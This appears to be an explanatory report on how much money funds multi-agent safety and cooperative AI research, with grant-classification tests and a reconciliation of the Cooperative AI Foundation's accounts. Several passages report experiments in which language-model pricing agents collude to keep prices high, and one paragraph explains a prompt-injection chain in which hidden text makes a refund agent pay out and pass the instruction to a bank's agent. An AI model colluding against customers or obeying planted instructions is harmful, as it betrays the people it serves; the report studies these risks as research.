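# How much money goes to cooperative AI and multi-agent safety research

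## Multi-agent safety research and the ways research money is reported

Multi-agent safety research is the study of harms that arise from interactions among AI agents, such as collusion, conflict, and failures that spread between agents. It overlaps with cooperative AI, a broader field whose researchers try to make AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and at helping people cooperate. Charities, companies and governments fund both fields and publish figures on that funding. The figures record money at different stages, from a donor's pledge to a researcher's receipt of the funds, so anyone who wants a total has to sort them by stage first.

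### Agents, principals and harm between them

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. By this definition, a program that books a flight, pays for it and later seeks a refund from the airline's own program is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the airline's refund policy is not. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The refund dispute has two principals, the traveller and the airline, who want different things.

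Most multi-agent systems today are teams of agents under a single principal, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals. That principal can change or switch off every agent in the team, but when several principals send agents into the same market or network, nobody can do so for all of them.

Two AI agents can each serve their own principal faithfully and still cause harm together. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two competing firms each let a language model agent set their prices. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales. The instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention colluding with a rival or punishing one for low prices. The agents could communicate only through their prices.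 They still quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price if they competed only once. With one wording of the instructions, profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage that advised against price wars, and substantially higher prices followed.

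Customers bear the cost, and no agent in the market acts on their behalf. An inspector who read either agent's instructions would find an ordinary request to make money.

How firms deploy the agents affects prices considerably. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents which set a price every round from a raw history that included rivals' prices could keep prices high, even where the products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market. When two competing agents instead worked from summaries of past results and revised a spread of possible prices every 25 rounds, prices fell towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt will miss part of what determines the price.

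### Where the field came from

The name "cooperative AI" comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda from DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It defines the subject as AI research that helps individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It groups the skills this requires into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making promises that others can rely on, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. Dafoe and colleagues warned that agents could also use these skills to exclude or coerce others. Research on multi-agent systems was already decades old, and they insisted that cooperative AI was more than a new umbrella term for it.

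Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) brought the idea to a wider scientific audience in *Cooperative AI*, a comment in *Nature*. They argued that scientists needed to reconceive AI as "deeply social". An excerpt published by the University of Waterloo includes their call for more research on norms, cooperative games, and social tools and infrastructure.

The emphasis moved from skills to dangers with Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field. It divides the ways in which groups of agents fail into three:

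- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one experiment the researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with an outcome that another choice could have improved for some of them at no cost to the rest. Wars and lawsuits belong here, and so does the exhaustion of a shared fishery.
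- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in the pricing experiment.

Conflict is the clearest example of why work on single agents is not enough. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its principal intends. If two principals have opposed interests, two perfectly aligned agents will continue the conflict for them, perhaps faster and on a larger scale than the principals could.

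This report compares funding for multi-agent safety research with funding for two neighbouring fields, interpretability and evaluations. Interpretability is research on how the internal workings of an AI model produce its outputs. Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, ranging from standardised benchmarks to open-ended probing by outside auditors. Interpretability is fairly easy to separate from multi-agent work. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for proposals, excludes the interpretability of individual agents as a single-agent topic. Evaluations are harder to separate because the same call invites proposals for tests of whether groups of agents have dangerous abilities that no member has alone, and a grant for such a test belongs to both fields.

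### One grant, several correct figures

Suppose that in March 2025 a donor promises a British charity £6 million for research on AI agents, in three yearly instalments. In April 2026 the charity opens a call for proposals worth up to £1.5 million. In November it chooses five teams, whose grants total £1.2 million. It sends one of them, a university group that studies pricing agents, a written offer of £300,000 over three years. The university receives its first £100,000 in January 2027. The example is invented, but real funders publish figures at these stages.

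| Stage | Date | Figure | Where a reader would usually find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | March 2025 | £6,000,000 | Donor's or charity's announcement |
| Call ceiling | April 2026 | £1,500,000 | Text of the call |
| Award | November 2026 | £300,000 | Charity's list of grants |
| Accounting expenditure | Year to December 2026 | £300,000 | Charity's annual accounts |
| Disbursement | January 2027, 2028 and 2029 | £100,000 each time | Payment records, if the charity publishes them |

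A **commitment** is a donor's promise of money, and some promises are firmer than others. *Transaction Type*, a list of definitions in the International Aid Transparency Initiative's standard for publishing aid data, reserves the word for a firm written obligation to provide a specified amount. It calls non-binding notice of a future commitment a "pledge". Press releases seldom distinguish the two, and charities can also use such terms loosely. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes its founding $15 million as a "commitment" but elsewhere on the same page refers to its "endowment", which normally means capital already in hand. At the commitment stage, nobody can know how much of the invented £6 million will go to multi-agent safety either, because the charity has not yet chosen any projects.

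The **call ceiling** is the most that a call for proposals may award. The 2026 call from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had a ceiling of $10 million, which was public before any team had applied. A funder that receives too few good proposals can award less than its ceiling, as the invented charity did when it awarded £300,000 less.

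The **award** is the first figure with a named recipient and a stated purpose, which lets a reader judge whether the work is multi-agent safety. It is also the figure that grant databases record most reliably. 360Giving's *Reference*, the guide to a British standard for publishing grant data, has separate fields for the amounts applied for, awarded and disbursed, but only the amount awarded is compulsory. In *Publishing grant data* (2026), the British government tells its own grant-makers to use this standard, so a public body can follow the guidance in full and leave the amount it has paid blank.

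**Accounting expenditure** is the stage most likely to mislead, because a charity can record a grant as spent before any money has moved. British charities follow the Charities SORP-Making Body's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025), a set of accounting rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under these rules, a private decision to make a grant is not an expense, but a written offer normally is, because the recipient can then reasonably expect the money. If the offer has no condition that would let the charity back out, the charity must record the whole sum at once, even if it pays over several years. All £300,000 therefore appears in 2026, and the accounts for 2027, 2028 and 2029 show little or nothing for the project, although work is well under way by then.

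Small changes to the paperwork move the figure. Had the offer letter gone out in January 2027, the 2026 accounts would show nothing for this grant. Suppose instead that the agreement makes the second and third payments depend on the team's performance, with a yearly review that could really end the funding. The charity would then normally enter only the first £100,000 in 2026, and the notes to its accounts would describe the rest as a promise it has not yet booked. A charity must also discount later payments to their present value where the difference is material. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, with payments due at once, after one year and after two, the sum is

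£100,000 + £100,000 ÷ 1.04 + £100,000 ÷ 1.04² ≈ £288,600,

and the missing £11,400 turns up as an expense in later years.

**Disbursement** is money actually paid to a recipient. Where a charity does not publish its payments grant by grant, a reader can often work out the yearly total from the accounts, which list the grants that the charity still owes:

grants paid in the year = grant expense for the year + grants owed at the start − grants owed at the end.

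For the invented grant in 2027, this gives £0 + £300,000 − £200,000 = £100,000. The formula ignores discounting and cancelled grants. It also covers everything the charity funds, so if the charity also pays for work on, say, AI and employment, the result won't show how much it paid for multi-agent work.

The terms for spending can also mislead. IATI defines "expenditure" as money that has gone out on goods and services for an activity, while an expense in a British charity's accounts can be a grant that the charity has only promised. The invented charity could therefore correctly report its 2026 spending on the pricing project as £300,000, based on its accounts, or as zero, based on its bank records.

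### Why anyone wants the total

People who work on multi-agent safety often describe it as neglected. Hammond and colleagues call the risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and offer two explanations: systems of many advanced agents were still rare, and researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making one agent safe. The first explanation is weaker now, since Casper and Mindermann report that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025. They still list managing multi-agent risks among the less mature practices, as an area of ongoing research.

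The Cooperative AI Foundation uses neglect as one of three criteria for choosing what to support, asking "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" A grant total is only partial evidence on that question. Companies may study how their own agents interact without giving anyone a grant, and the funders behind the 2026 call expect market forces to deal with some of the problems. Even with a large total, almost no one could be working on a particular danger, such as collusion. But a field that is short of researchers is usually short of money to pay them, and its funding, unlike the attention it gets, can be compared with what interpretability and evaluations receive. The claim of neglect is therefore partly a claim about money, and that part can be checked if the sums being compared come from the same stage of funding.

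## Deciding which grants to count

Adding up the money for multi-agent safety requires an inclusion rule, a written statement of what a grant must be about to count. The choice of rule can change the total substantially. For example, five grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation, worth about $874,000 in total, all belong to cooperative AI in a broad sense, but only two of them, worth about $331,000, pay for multi-agent safety research by the tests below.

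### Three tests for a grant

- **Agents:** do the researchers study how two or more AI agents interact?
- **Principals:** do those agents serve different principals?
- **Purpose:** is the main aim to understand or reduce harm from the interaction?

A grant that passes all three goes into the narrow count. The wide count adds agent security and the rest of cooperative AI. Agent security is research on protecting AI agents, and the channels they use to deal with each other, from attack and fraud.

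Agents in a laboratory rarely work for anyone real, so research passes the principals test if its agents represent parties that nobody controls as a group. The pricing agents of Fish and colleagues, for example, represented rival firms. Different principals can also share a goal, as the owners of the cars in the ambulance experiment would. Research on failures within one company's own team of agents is multi-agent safety research in the ordinary sense, but it fails the test because it has only one principal, so it belongs only in the wide count.

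Funders seldom say how a grant divides between several aims. The simplest convention is to let the whole sum follow the main one.

### A strict boundary and a broad one

Funders have set their own boundaries. The 2026 joint call from Schmidt Sciences and its partners, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists ten kinds of work that are ineligible for funding.

| Outside the joint call | Matching test |
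|---|---|
| Safety of a single agent: its alignment, interpretability, robustness and oversight | Agents |
| Making individual agents more cooperative, where evaluation stops at one agent or a pair | Agents |
| Solutions that need one principal with control over every agent | Principals |
| Work that mainly makes agents more capable, including at cooperating, without a clear safety motivation | Purpose |
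| AI that helps people cooperate, such as tools for mediation or democratic institutions | Purpose |
| Unequal access to capable agents, and concentration of power | None |
| Conceptual or policy work with no technical element or plausible path to one | None |
| Toy systems, such as simple repeated games, with no credible way to extend the results to realistic agents | None |
| Standard tools for identity or reputation, applied without regard to what is different about AI agents | None |
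| Commercial products | None |

Half of this list follows the three tests, but the rest has more to do with what these funders wanted to support in this call. They describe unequal access to agents as related to multi-agent safety but part of a distinct agenda, and say they left out some topics because other channels already support them. An inclusion rule that copied all ten items would exclude some research on harm between the agents of different principals.

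The Cooperative AI Foundation's legal purposes are much broader. According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the charity exists to advance AI research with a focus on "cooperative intelligence", meaning methods for cooperation with other AI systems, humans, or both, and to promote the safe use, development and regulation of AI. The second purpose does not mention cooperation, so the foundation could fund ordinary single-agent safety work. A grant therefore does not qualify even for the wide count just because the foundation funded it.

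The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gives a more usable boundary for cooperative AI. A project should address a cooperation problem that typically involves several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent. The foundation generally turns down work on aligning one AI agent with one person. It also rates projects poorly if everyone in the setting they study has the same objective, because it expects the most important failures to occur between agents with different objectives.

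The Cooperative AI Foundation uses both boundaries. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* repeats the joint call's exclusions, which rule out AI for human cooperation, while its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* invites proposals on that subject for the foundation's own grants.

### Five grants put to the tests

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists the awards for Policy Aggregation and Emergent Norms, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists the other three. Two of the five are in pounds or Swedish kronor, converted to dollars below at round rates of $1.30 to the pound and 10 kronor to the dollar.

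**Policy Aggregation** ($233,264) went to Ariel Procaccia at Harvard University. The project studies how one AI system should act for a group of people who want different things. The paper *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses "agents" to mean the people whose preferences the system has to combine. In its experiments, a single decision-maker can inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and the people it serves disagree about which warehouses matter. Maximising the sum of everyone's rewards almost ignored one person, while a rule based on how each person ranks the possible policies gave much more even results. The grant fails the agents test because there is only one AI system, though a keyword search for "agents" would have misclassified it. It fits the wide count because several people with conflicting interests share that system.

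**AI for Humanitarian Crisis Negotiation and Beyond** ($213,707), led by Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard, is harder to place. Her team plans to use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, to work out how coalitions could form. Language models will extract key facts from negotiation case files, and frontline negotiators will then try out the result. Several artificial agents with different goals interact in the simulation, so on a generous reading the project passes the agents and principals tests. It fails the purpose test because it aims to help human negotiators rather than address harm between AI agents.

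**Other-Regarding Goals** (£74,344, or about $97,000) went to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. She is studying how a model might acquire goals that concern other agents' preferences, such as spite. She varies how often the training data shows behaviour consistent with such a goal, then checks whether the model is more likely to pick up the goal in later reinforcement learning. The purpose is clearly safety, and a spiteful agent would harm others, but she is studying the training of one model, so the grant fails the agents test.

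The decision that Taylor's project fails the agents test is the classification most open to dispute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* makes the causes of traits like spite a high priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* gives a reason to connect such traits with groups of agents: training that rewards a model for beating others could select for spite. A project that trained competing agents and measured the resulting spite would pass the test. Taylor's project would pass too if the test were based on where the harm occurs instead of what the researchers study.

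**The SIPRI scoping study** (373,000 kronor, or about $37,000) meets every criterion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute set out to examine how interacting AI agents could affect international peace and security. An essay made possible by the grant describes a harm between agents with different principals, in which two states' attacking and defending cyber agents each learn that aggression works, so both sides escalate. The study probably still wouldn't qualify for the joint call because it is non-technical, although the essay recommends neutral test environments for models from different companies, which is close to what the call most encourages researchers to build.

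**Emergent Norms for Sustainable Cooperation** ($293,574) went to Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington to study how norms of cooperation arise among self-interested AI agents. The grant description mentions GovSim, a simulation he built with Piatti, Jin and colleagues for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one scenario, language model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

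Piatti and colleagues ran this scenario and two equivalent ones with models available in 2024. The best model kept the resource from running out for the full twelve months in 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. When the researchers added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit, the figure fell to 33 per cent. Each agent pursues its own gain, no single party controls them all, and the failure is the exhaustion of a shared resource, which Hammond and colleagues class as conflict. The grant passes all three tests, though the purpose test takes some judgement because the grant's description mentions cooperation but not safety.

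| Grant | Share of the five | Agents | Principals | Purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Aggregation | 27% | No | – | – | Wide only |
| Humanitarian negotiation | 24% | In simulation | In simulation | No | Wide only |
| Other-Regarding Goals | 11% | No | – | Yes | Wide only |
| SIPRI study | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow and wide |
| Emergent Norms | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow and wide |

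The narrow count is 62 per cent smaller than the wide one. The agents test accounts for 38 percentage points of the reduction and the purpose test for 24. By comparison, a ten-cent change in the pound's value would alter the total by less than 1 per cent, and discounting the invented three-year grant in the previous section changed its value by about 4 per cent. The five grants were chosen because they raise different problems, so 62 per cent is not an estimate for everything the foundation funds.

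Stricter rules can lower the figure further. Requiring technical work removes the SIPRI study. The joint call's exclusion of toy systems might also remove Emergent Norms, since GovSim's agents talk in ordinary language but manage a resource that follows a one-line rule. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that GovSim also relied on agents knowing explicitly how their choices would be rewarded, whereas the agents in the newer experiment had to learn this from experience. A strict reader could therefore count none of the $874,000. That seems too strict for a count of the field, because a simplified experiment on a multi-agent harm is still research on that harm.

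### Hard cases

General multi-agent reinforcement learning easily passes the agents test and often passes the principals test, but whether it passes the purpose test is harder to judge. The foundation gave £166,370 to help set up Jakob Foerster's laboratory at the University of Oxford, which works broadly on machine learning among several agents. The grant description is about agents influencing each other's learning so as to cooperate better. It doesn't mention any harm, so the grant goes in the wide count. The foundation also gave $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, whose research is similarly general. According to the description, this lab studies how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", so the grant passes the purpose test.

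One sentence in a funder's summary therefore determines how half a million dollars is classified. For large grants, it is worth reading one or two of the resulting papers before deciding. Papers can indicate a grant's purpose but not its size. Alamdari and colleagues, for example, thank the foundation alongside two Canadian funding sources, the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research.

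The wide count also needs a limit, or it will include research on robot teams and video games that has little to do with the field. A workable limit is to count only research on self-interested agents whose goals partly conflict, which is the focus of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*.

Capability work described as safety is harder to detect because the same skill can serve both purposes. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that an agent that understands others well can also deceive them, and that one that can make binding promises can also make credible threats. It therefore tries to support work that advances cooperative skills more than dangerous ones. The joint call excludes projects whose main product is a system that performs better at a task, with safety analysis second, "regardless of framing".

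The joint call's rule is better for the narrow count. One practical way to apply it is to ask whether anyone would know more about a harm, or how to prevent it, if the project succeeded completely. For example, the foundation gave $134,175 to a contest that drew 672 entries and tested how well agents could coordinate, bargain and enforce agreements with unfamiliar partners. Success would mean better scores for cooperation, so the contest belongs in the wide count. A tool that detects secret coordination between agents would qualify for the narrow count.

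A funder's label is also not enough to decide whether a grant counts. The "multi-agent security" heading in the Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers both preventing collusion and AI tools that help groups of people reach consensus. One of the institute's past grants paid for game environments meant to support both safety and capabilities research. When a grant's description gives safety and capabilities equal weight, the cautious choice is to include the grant in the wide count and mark it as doubtful.

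In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its principal. An airline's refund agent might read a hidden line in a customer's message and pay out money it should not. The joint call treats defences against this as single-agent safety, but it invites research on attacks that spread between agents. For example, the refund agent might pass the hidden instruction to a bank's agent, which then obeys it too.

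The narrow count should use the same distinction. A defence for one agent is still agent security, so it belongs in the wide count, along with work such as ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British government programme. General computer security does not belong there, even if AI companies benefit from it. Single-agent defences could easily become a large part of the wide count, so they should be listed separately within it.

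### Which count to use

The main argument for a narrow rule is that the claim of neglect is about the dangers of interacting agents. If a funder doubled its spending on negotiation tools but funded no new studies of collusion, the wide count would still rise. A narrow total is also fairer to compare with spending on interpretability, because it excludes money meant mainly for purposes other than safety.

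Supporters of a wide rule can reply that the narrow one divides a single body of research. Training a model to be less spiteful, if that is possible, may prevent a conflict that no later study of agent networks could stop, yet the agents test excludes that work. Some funders want the two kinds of work combined. The Foresight Institute's 2026 call, *Coordination and accountability*, says that the best proposals will show how cooperation between agents and safeguards against its abuse reinforce each other. A wide rule also reduces the need to guess a grant's purpose from a one-paragraph description.

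These are good reasons to publish a wide count, but they do not make it evidence on whether multi-agent safety is neglected. The narrow count is the right one for that claim, with the wide count beside it as an upper figure. Anyone publishing both should also list each excluded grant with the test it failed, so that a reader who disagrees about Other-Regarding Goals can reclassify its $97,000 without changing the rest.

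## Counting the Cooperative AI Foundation's money

*Cooperative AI Foundation*, a profile on the charity jobs website Idealist, lists "an initial endowment of $15 million" for the foundation. Invested at 4 per cent, an endowment of that size would fund about $600,000 of grants a year without shrinking. The foundation's filings instead show that one donor pledged money and then paid it in yearly instalments.

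### The $15 million

The donor was the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. In 2021 it wrote on the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding page, "We have committed $15 million USD". The *Polaris Ventures* wiki entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, puts the donor's assets at around $200 million in July 2022, enough to cover the commitment.

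The Charity Commission's *Financial history* for the foundation lists endowment income of £0 for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Those figures would not include an endowment given in 2021, so the balance sheets are better evidence of whether the foundation has one. At the end of 2024 it held £2.72 million after debts, all of it unrestricted, meaning the trustees could spend it on any of the charity's purposes. The foundation kept its reserves in cash and earned £928 from investments over the three periods. At 4 per cent interest, its average cash balance in 2024 would have earned about £150,000.

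The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* describes income of £1,948,409 as the 2023 instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* reports $3.0 million as the 2024 instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic. These are almost certainly the same commitment in two currencies, because £8.95 million comes to $11.4 million at $1.27 to the pound.

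That leaves $3.6 million of the founding $15 million outside the four-year commitment. The trustees' reports don't explain the difference or give the date the four years began, but earlier income can roughly account for it. Before 2023 the foundation recorded donations of £413,991 and then £2,423,939, which total $3.6 million at the same exchange rate, or $3.4 million at $1.20 to the pound, which is closer to the rate in late 2022. If so, the four years run from 2023 to 2026, with a little under $3 million due in each of the last two.

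A second explanation also fits the figures. In 2021 the donor promised $3 million directly to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. If the $15 million included that gift and the four years began in 2022, the total is again about $15 million. But the EA Forum entry lists the two promises separately, four months apart, so the first explanation is more likely. The foundation's 2026 accounts should show which is right, because an instalment falls due that year only under the first explanation.

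The direct gift matters to a count whichever explanation is right. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced the $3 million gift alongside its own $500,000 for the same laboratory, but the foundation's grant list omits the gift because it came from the donor. The gift is equal to about four-fifths of the total of all grants on that list.

### What the accounts record

The Charity Commission's totals for the foundation start partway through its history. Companies House's *Filing history for Cooperative AI Foundation* shows that the company was formed on 30 June 2021 and later shortened an accounting period to end in December 2022. It became a registered charity only on 12 December 2022, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, a website that republishes charity data. The "2022" column on the Commission's page therefore covers six months. The page omits the previous twelve months,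 but the accounts of the Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) give them as comparative figures.

| Period | Income | Total expenditure | Grant expense | Cash at end | Funds after debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2022 | £418,725 | £292,021 | £241,779 | £128,175 | £126,704 |
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £12,750 | £201,436 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | £3,605,905 | £2,084,607 |
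| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | £3,964,133 | £2,720,897 |

The foundation has also filed accounts for 2025, which would be the next to add to the table. The company listing *Cooperative AI Foundation* gives 31 December 2025 as the date of the latest set.

The Charity Commission's page gives different grant figures from the foundation's own accounts. The page lists grants to institutions but not to individuals, so its 2024 figure of £750,100 leaves out £278,142, or 27 per cent of the year's total. For the second half of 2022 it shows £0, although the accounts record £12,750 in grants to institutions.

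The income column includes money the foundation had not yet received, because accounting rules let a charity record a donation as income once it is entitled to the money and likely to receive it. Of the £2.42 million recorded for the second half of 2022, £2.26 million had not arrived by the end of December. The foundation ended the year with only £201,436 in the bank.

The foundation likewise records grant expenses before paying them, because its stated policy is to charge an unconditional grant in the year it makes the offer. The heading "grant disbursals" in its accounts therefore covers money promised as well as money paid. For example, Stanford University's $500,000 grant runs from 2024 to 2025, but the whole sum, £392,695, is in the accounts for 2023.

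How much money had the grantees received? The balance sheets allow an estimate. At the end of 2022 the line for "accruals and deferred income", where unpaid grants would sit, stood at £5,400, exactly the auditor's fee. A year later it was £1,525,436, and at the end of 2024 it was £1,259,245. If nearly all of the two later figures consists of grants the foundation still owed, it paid

- about £0.29 million in 2023 (£1.81 million of grant expense, less £1.52 million still owed at the end of the year);
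- about £1.29 million in 2024 (£1.03 million of grant expense, plus £1.53 million owed at the start, less £1.26 million owed at the end).

Grant expense fell by 43 per cent between the two years, while payments to grantees probably more than quadrupled. A chart of grant expense would make the foundation appear to be cutting back in the year when most of its money reached researchers.

The same method gives the position at the end of 2024, more than three and a half years after the donor's announcement.

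| Stage | Total by December 2024 | In dollars at $1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding commitment | – | $15.0 million |
| Donations recorded as income | £7.15 million | $9.1 million |
| Grant expense | £3.09 million | $3.9 million |
| Paid to grantees (estimate) | £1.84 million | $2.3 million |

Less than a sixth of the headline figure had reached grantees. Much of the rest was either still due from the donor or in the bank, but some had paid for the foundation's own work. In 2024 it spent £381,545 on staff and £249,931 on events, including a summer school and a retreat for senior researchers. The staff costs cover research as well as administration. The foundation did much of the work on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that year, and its research director, Lewis Hammond, is the report's lead author. Counting only grants therefore leaves out some in-house multi-agent safety research, but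 counting all spending would include the summer school and insurance. It is better to count grants and mention the in-house research separately, without a figure, because the accounts don't divide staff time by subject.

### From £657,000 to £1,028,238

The foundation has published two different totals for 2024, and both are correct. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) gives £657,000 for the year's new grants. The accounts give £1,028,238, and the note that itemises this figure explains most of the difference.

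| Recipient or purpose | Amount | Part of the £657,000? |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | £276,001 | Yes |
| University of Washington | £233,416 | Yes |
| Harvard University | £169,401 | Yes |
| PhD fellowships | £278,142 | No |
| MATS Research | £54,544 | No |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | £14,533 | No |
| MLChallenges | £1,495 | No |
| Conference attendance | £706 | No |
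| **Total** | **£1,028,238** | |

The smaller figure covers the three research proposals that the foundation funded through its open call. PhD fellowships account for three-quarters of the £371,238 gap, and training programmes and other small payments account for another £71,278. The remaining £21,818 arises because the three university grants total £678,818 in the accounts, not £657,000. The exchange rate can explain this difference, because the foundation made the awards in dollars. They total $854,705, which is £657,000 at about $1.30 to the pound and £678,818 at about $1.26.

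Counting only the three university grants as research money would be a mistake. The MATS and PIBBSS programmes pair early-career researchers with mentors. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025), one PIBBSS fellow, Aron Vallinder, studied how norms of cooperation evolve in populations of language model agents. The University of Washington grant, *Emergent Norms for Sustainable Cooperation*, covers much the same subject, but the payment for his work is listed under training.

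The foundation chose its first fellows in the autumn of 2024 and offered places to 16 people, eight of them with full funding. It does not publish a sum for each fellow, so nobody can sort the £278,142 for fellowships by topic. The whole amount therefore belongs in the wide count as a single item.

The sum may also cover only part of what the fellows will receive. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), the best-funded members of the second cohort can get up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years. If the first cohort had similar terms, eight people would cost up to about £252,000 for one year and £756,000 for three. The £278,142 looks much more like one year's funding. Further expenses for the same eight people could then appear in 2025 and 2026, and someone comparing years might mistake them for new awards.

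### Seventeen published grants

The other way to get a total is to add up the grants on the Cooperative AI Foundation's own list, and only this method shows what each grant is for. By July 2025 the foundation had published 17 grants across two pages, in four currencies. The conversions below use $1.27 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro, the rates implied by most of the 2023 accounts, and a round 10 kronor to the dollar.

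| Currency | Grants | Sum | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | 11 | $3,086,800 | $3,086,800 |
| Pounds | 3 | £250,714 | $318,407 |
| Euros | 1 | €172,000 | $189,200 |
| Swedish kronor | 2 | 1,012,830 kr | $101,283 |
| **Total** | **17** | | **$3,695,690** |

The total is $3.7 million, and converting at $1.30 to the pound instead would add less than $8,000. This total is already out of date, because when the Cooperative AI Foundation published the last five of the 17 grants, it mentioned four more from 2025 that it had not yet described. On the foundation's *Blog*, the grant list now has the date 20 April 2026, so a fresh count should use that version.

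Readers can check most of the list against the accounts, award by award. For an award listed in dollars, dividing that amount by the amount in pounds in the accounts should give a plausible exchange rate.

| Recipient | Published award | Entry in the accounts | Year | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $500,000 | £392,695 | 2023 | 1.27 |
| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | £353,426 | 2023 | 1.27 |
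| Harvard (two grants) | $373,264 | £293,158 | 2023 | 1.27 |
| MIT | $134,175 | £110,044 | 2023 | 1.22 |
| Cornell | $123,682 | £194,277 | 2023 | 0.64 |
| Michigan | $347,424 | £276,001 | 2024 | 1.26 |
| Washington | $293,574 | £233,416 | 2024 | 1.26 |
| Harvard | $213,707 | £169,401 | 2024 | 1.26 |

Cornell's entry is the exception, because its two figures imply a pound worth only 64 cents. At $1.27 to the pound, £194,277 is almost exactly twice the published award. Perhaps the list gives one year of a two-year grant, or the foundation entered the grant twice. Until the foundation confirms the amount, any total should note that Joseph Halpern's project at Cornell, on how AI agents could recognise and signal intentions, may have received $124,000 or $247,000.

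The grants from 2021 are harder to match to the accounts. That year the foundation announced $500,000 for the Carnegie Mellon laboratory and $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt's work at the University of Oxford, which the list now gives as £166,370. It promised both more than a year before the charity was registered, so the Charity Commission's page would be a poor place to look for them. The Oxford grant fits within the £241,779 of grant expense for the year to June 2022 and leaves £75,409. The 2023 accounts then include £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon. Together with the £75,409, that comes to about $488,000, close enough to $500,000 to suggest that the foundation recorded the Carnegie Mellon award in parts, as its policy allows when a grant has conditions.

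If that is right, the trustees' description of the 2023 total as new grant approvals is imprecise, because about £1.5 million of the £1.81 million was new and the rest had been promised two years earlier.

With these matches in place, the accounts and the list can be reconciled. On the accounts side, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant expense, July 2021 to December 2024 | £3,094,344 |
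| Less PhD fellowships | −£278,142 |
| Less training programmes and other small payments | −£71,278 |
| Less grants from July to December 2022, which match nothing on the list | −£12,750 |
| Less half of the Cornell entry | −£97,139 |
| **Left to match the list** | **£2,635,035** |

Four of the 17 published grants do not appear in the accounts to December 2024. Three began in 2025. The fourth, $150,974 to New York University, is listed as starting in 2024, but the foundation presumably made a firm offer only later. Without those four, the published grants total $3,349,016, or about £2,637,000, which is within roughly £2,000 of the comparable total from the accounts. The match is partly luck, because small differences in exchange rates happen to cancel out, but no large grant is missing from either total.

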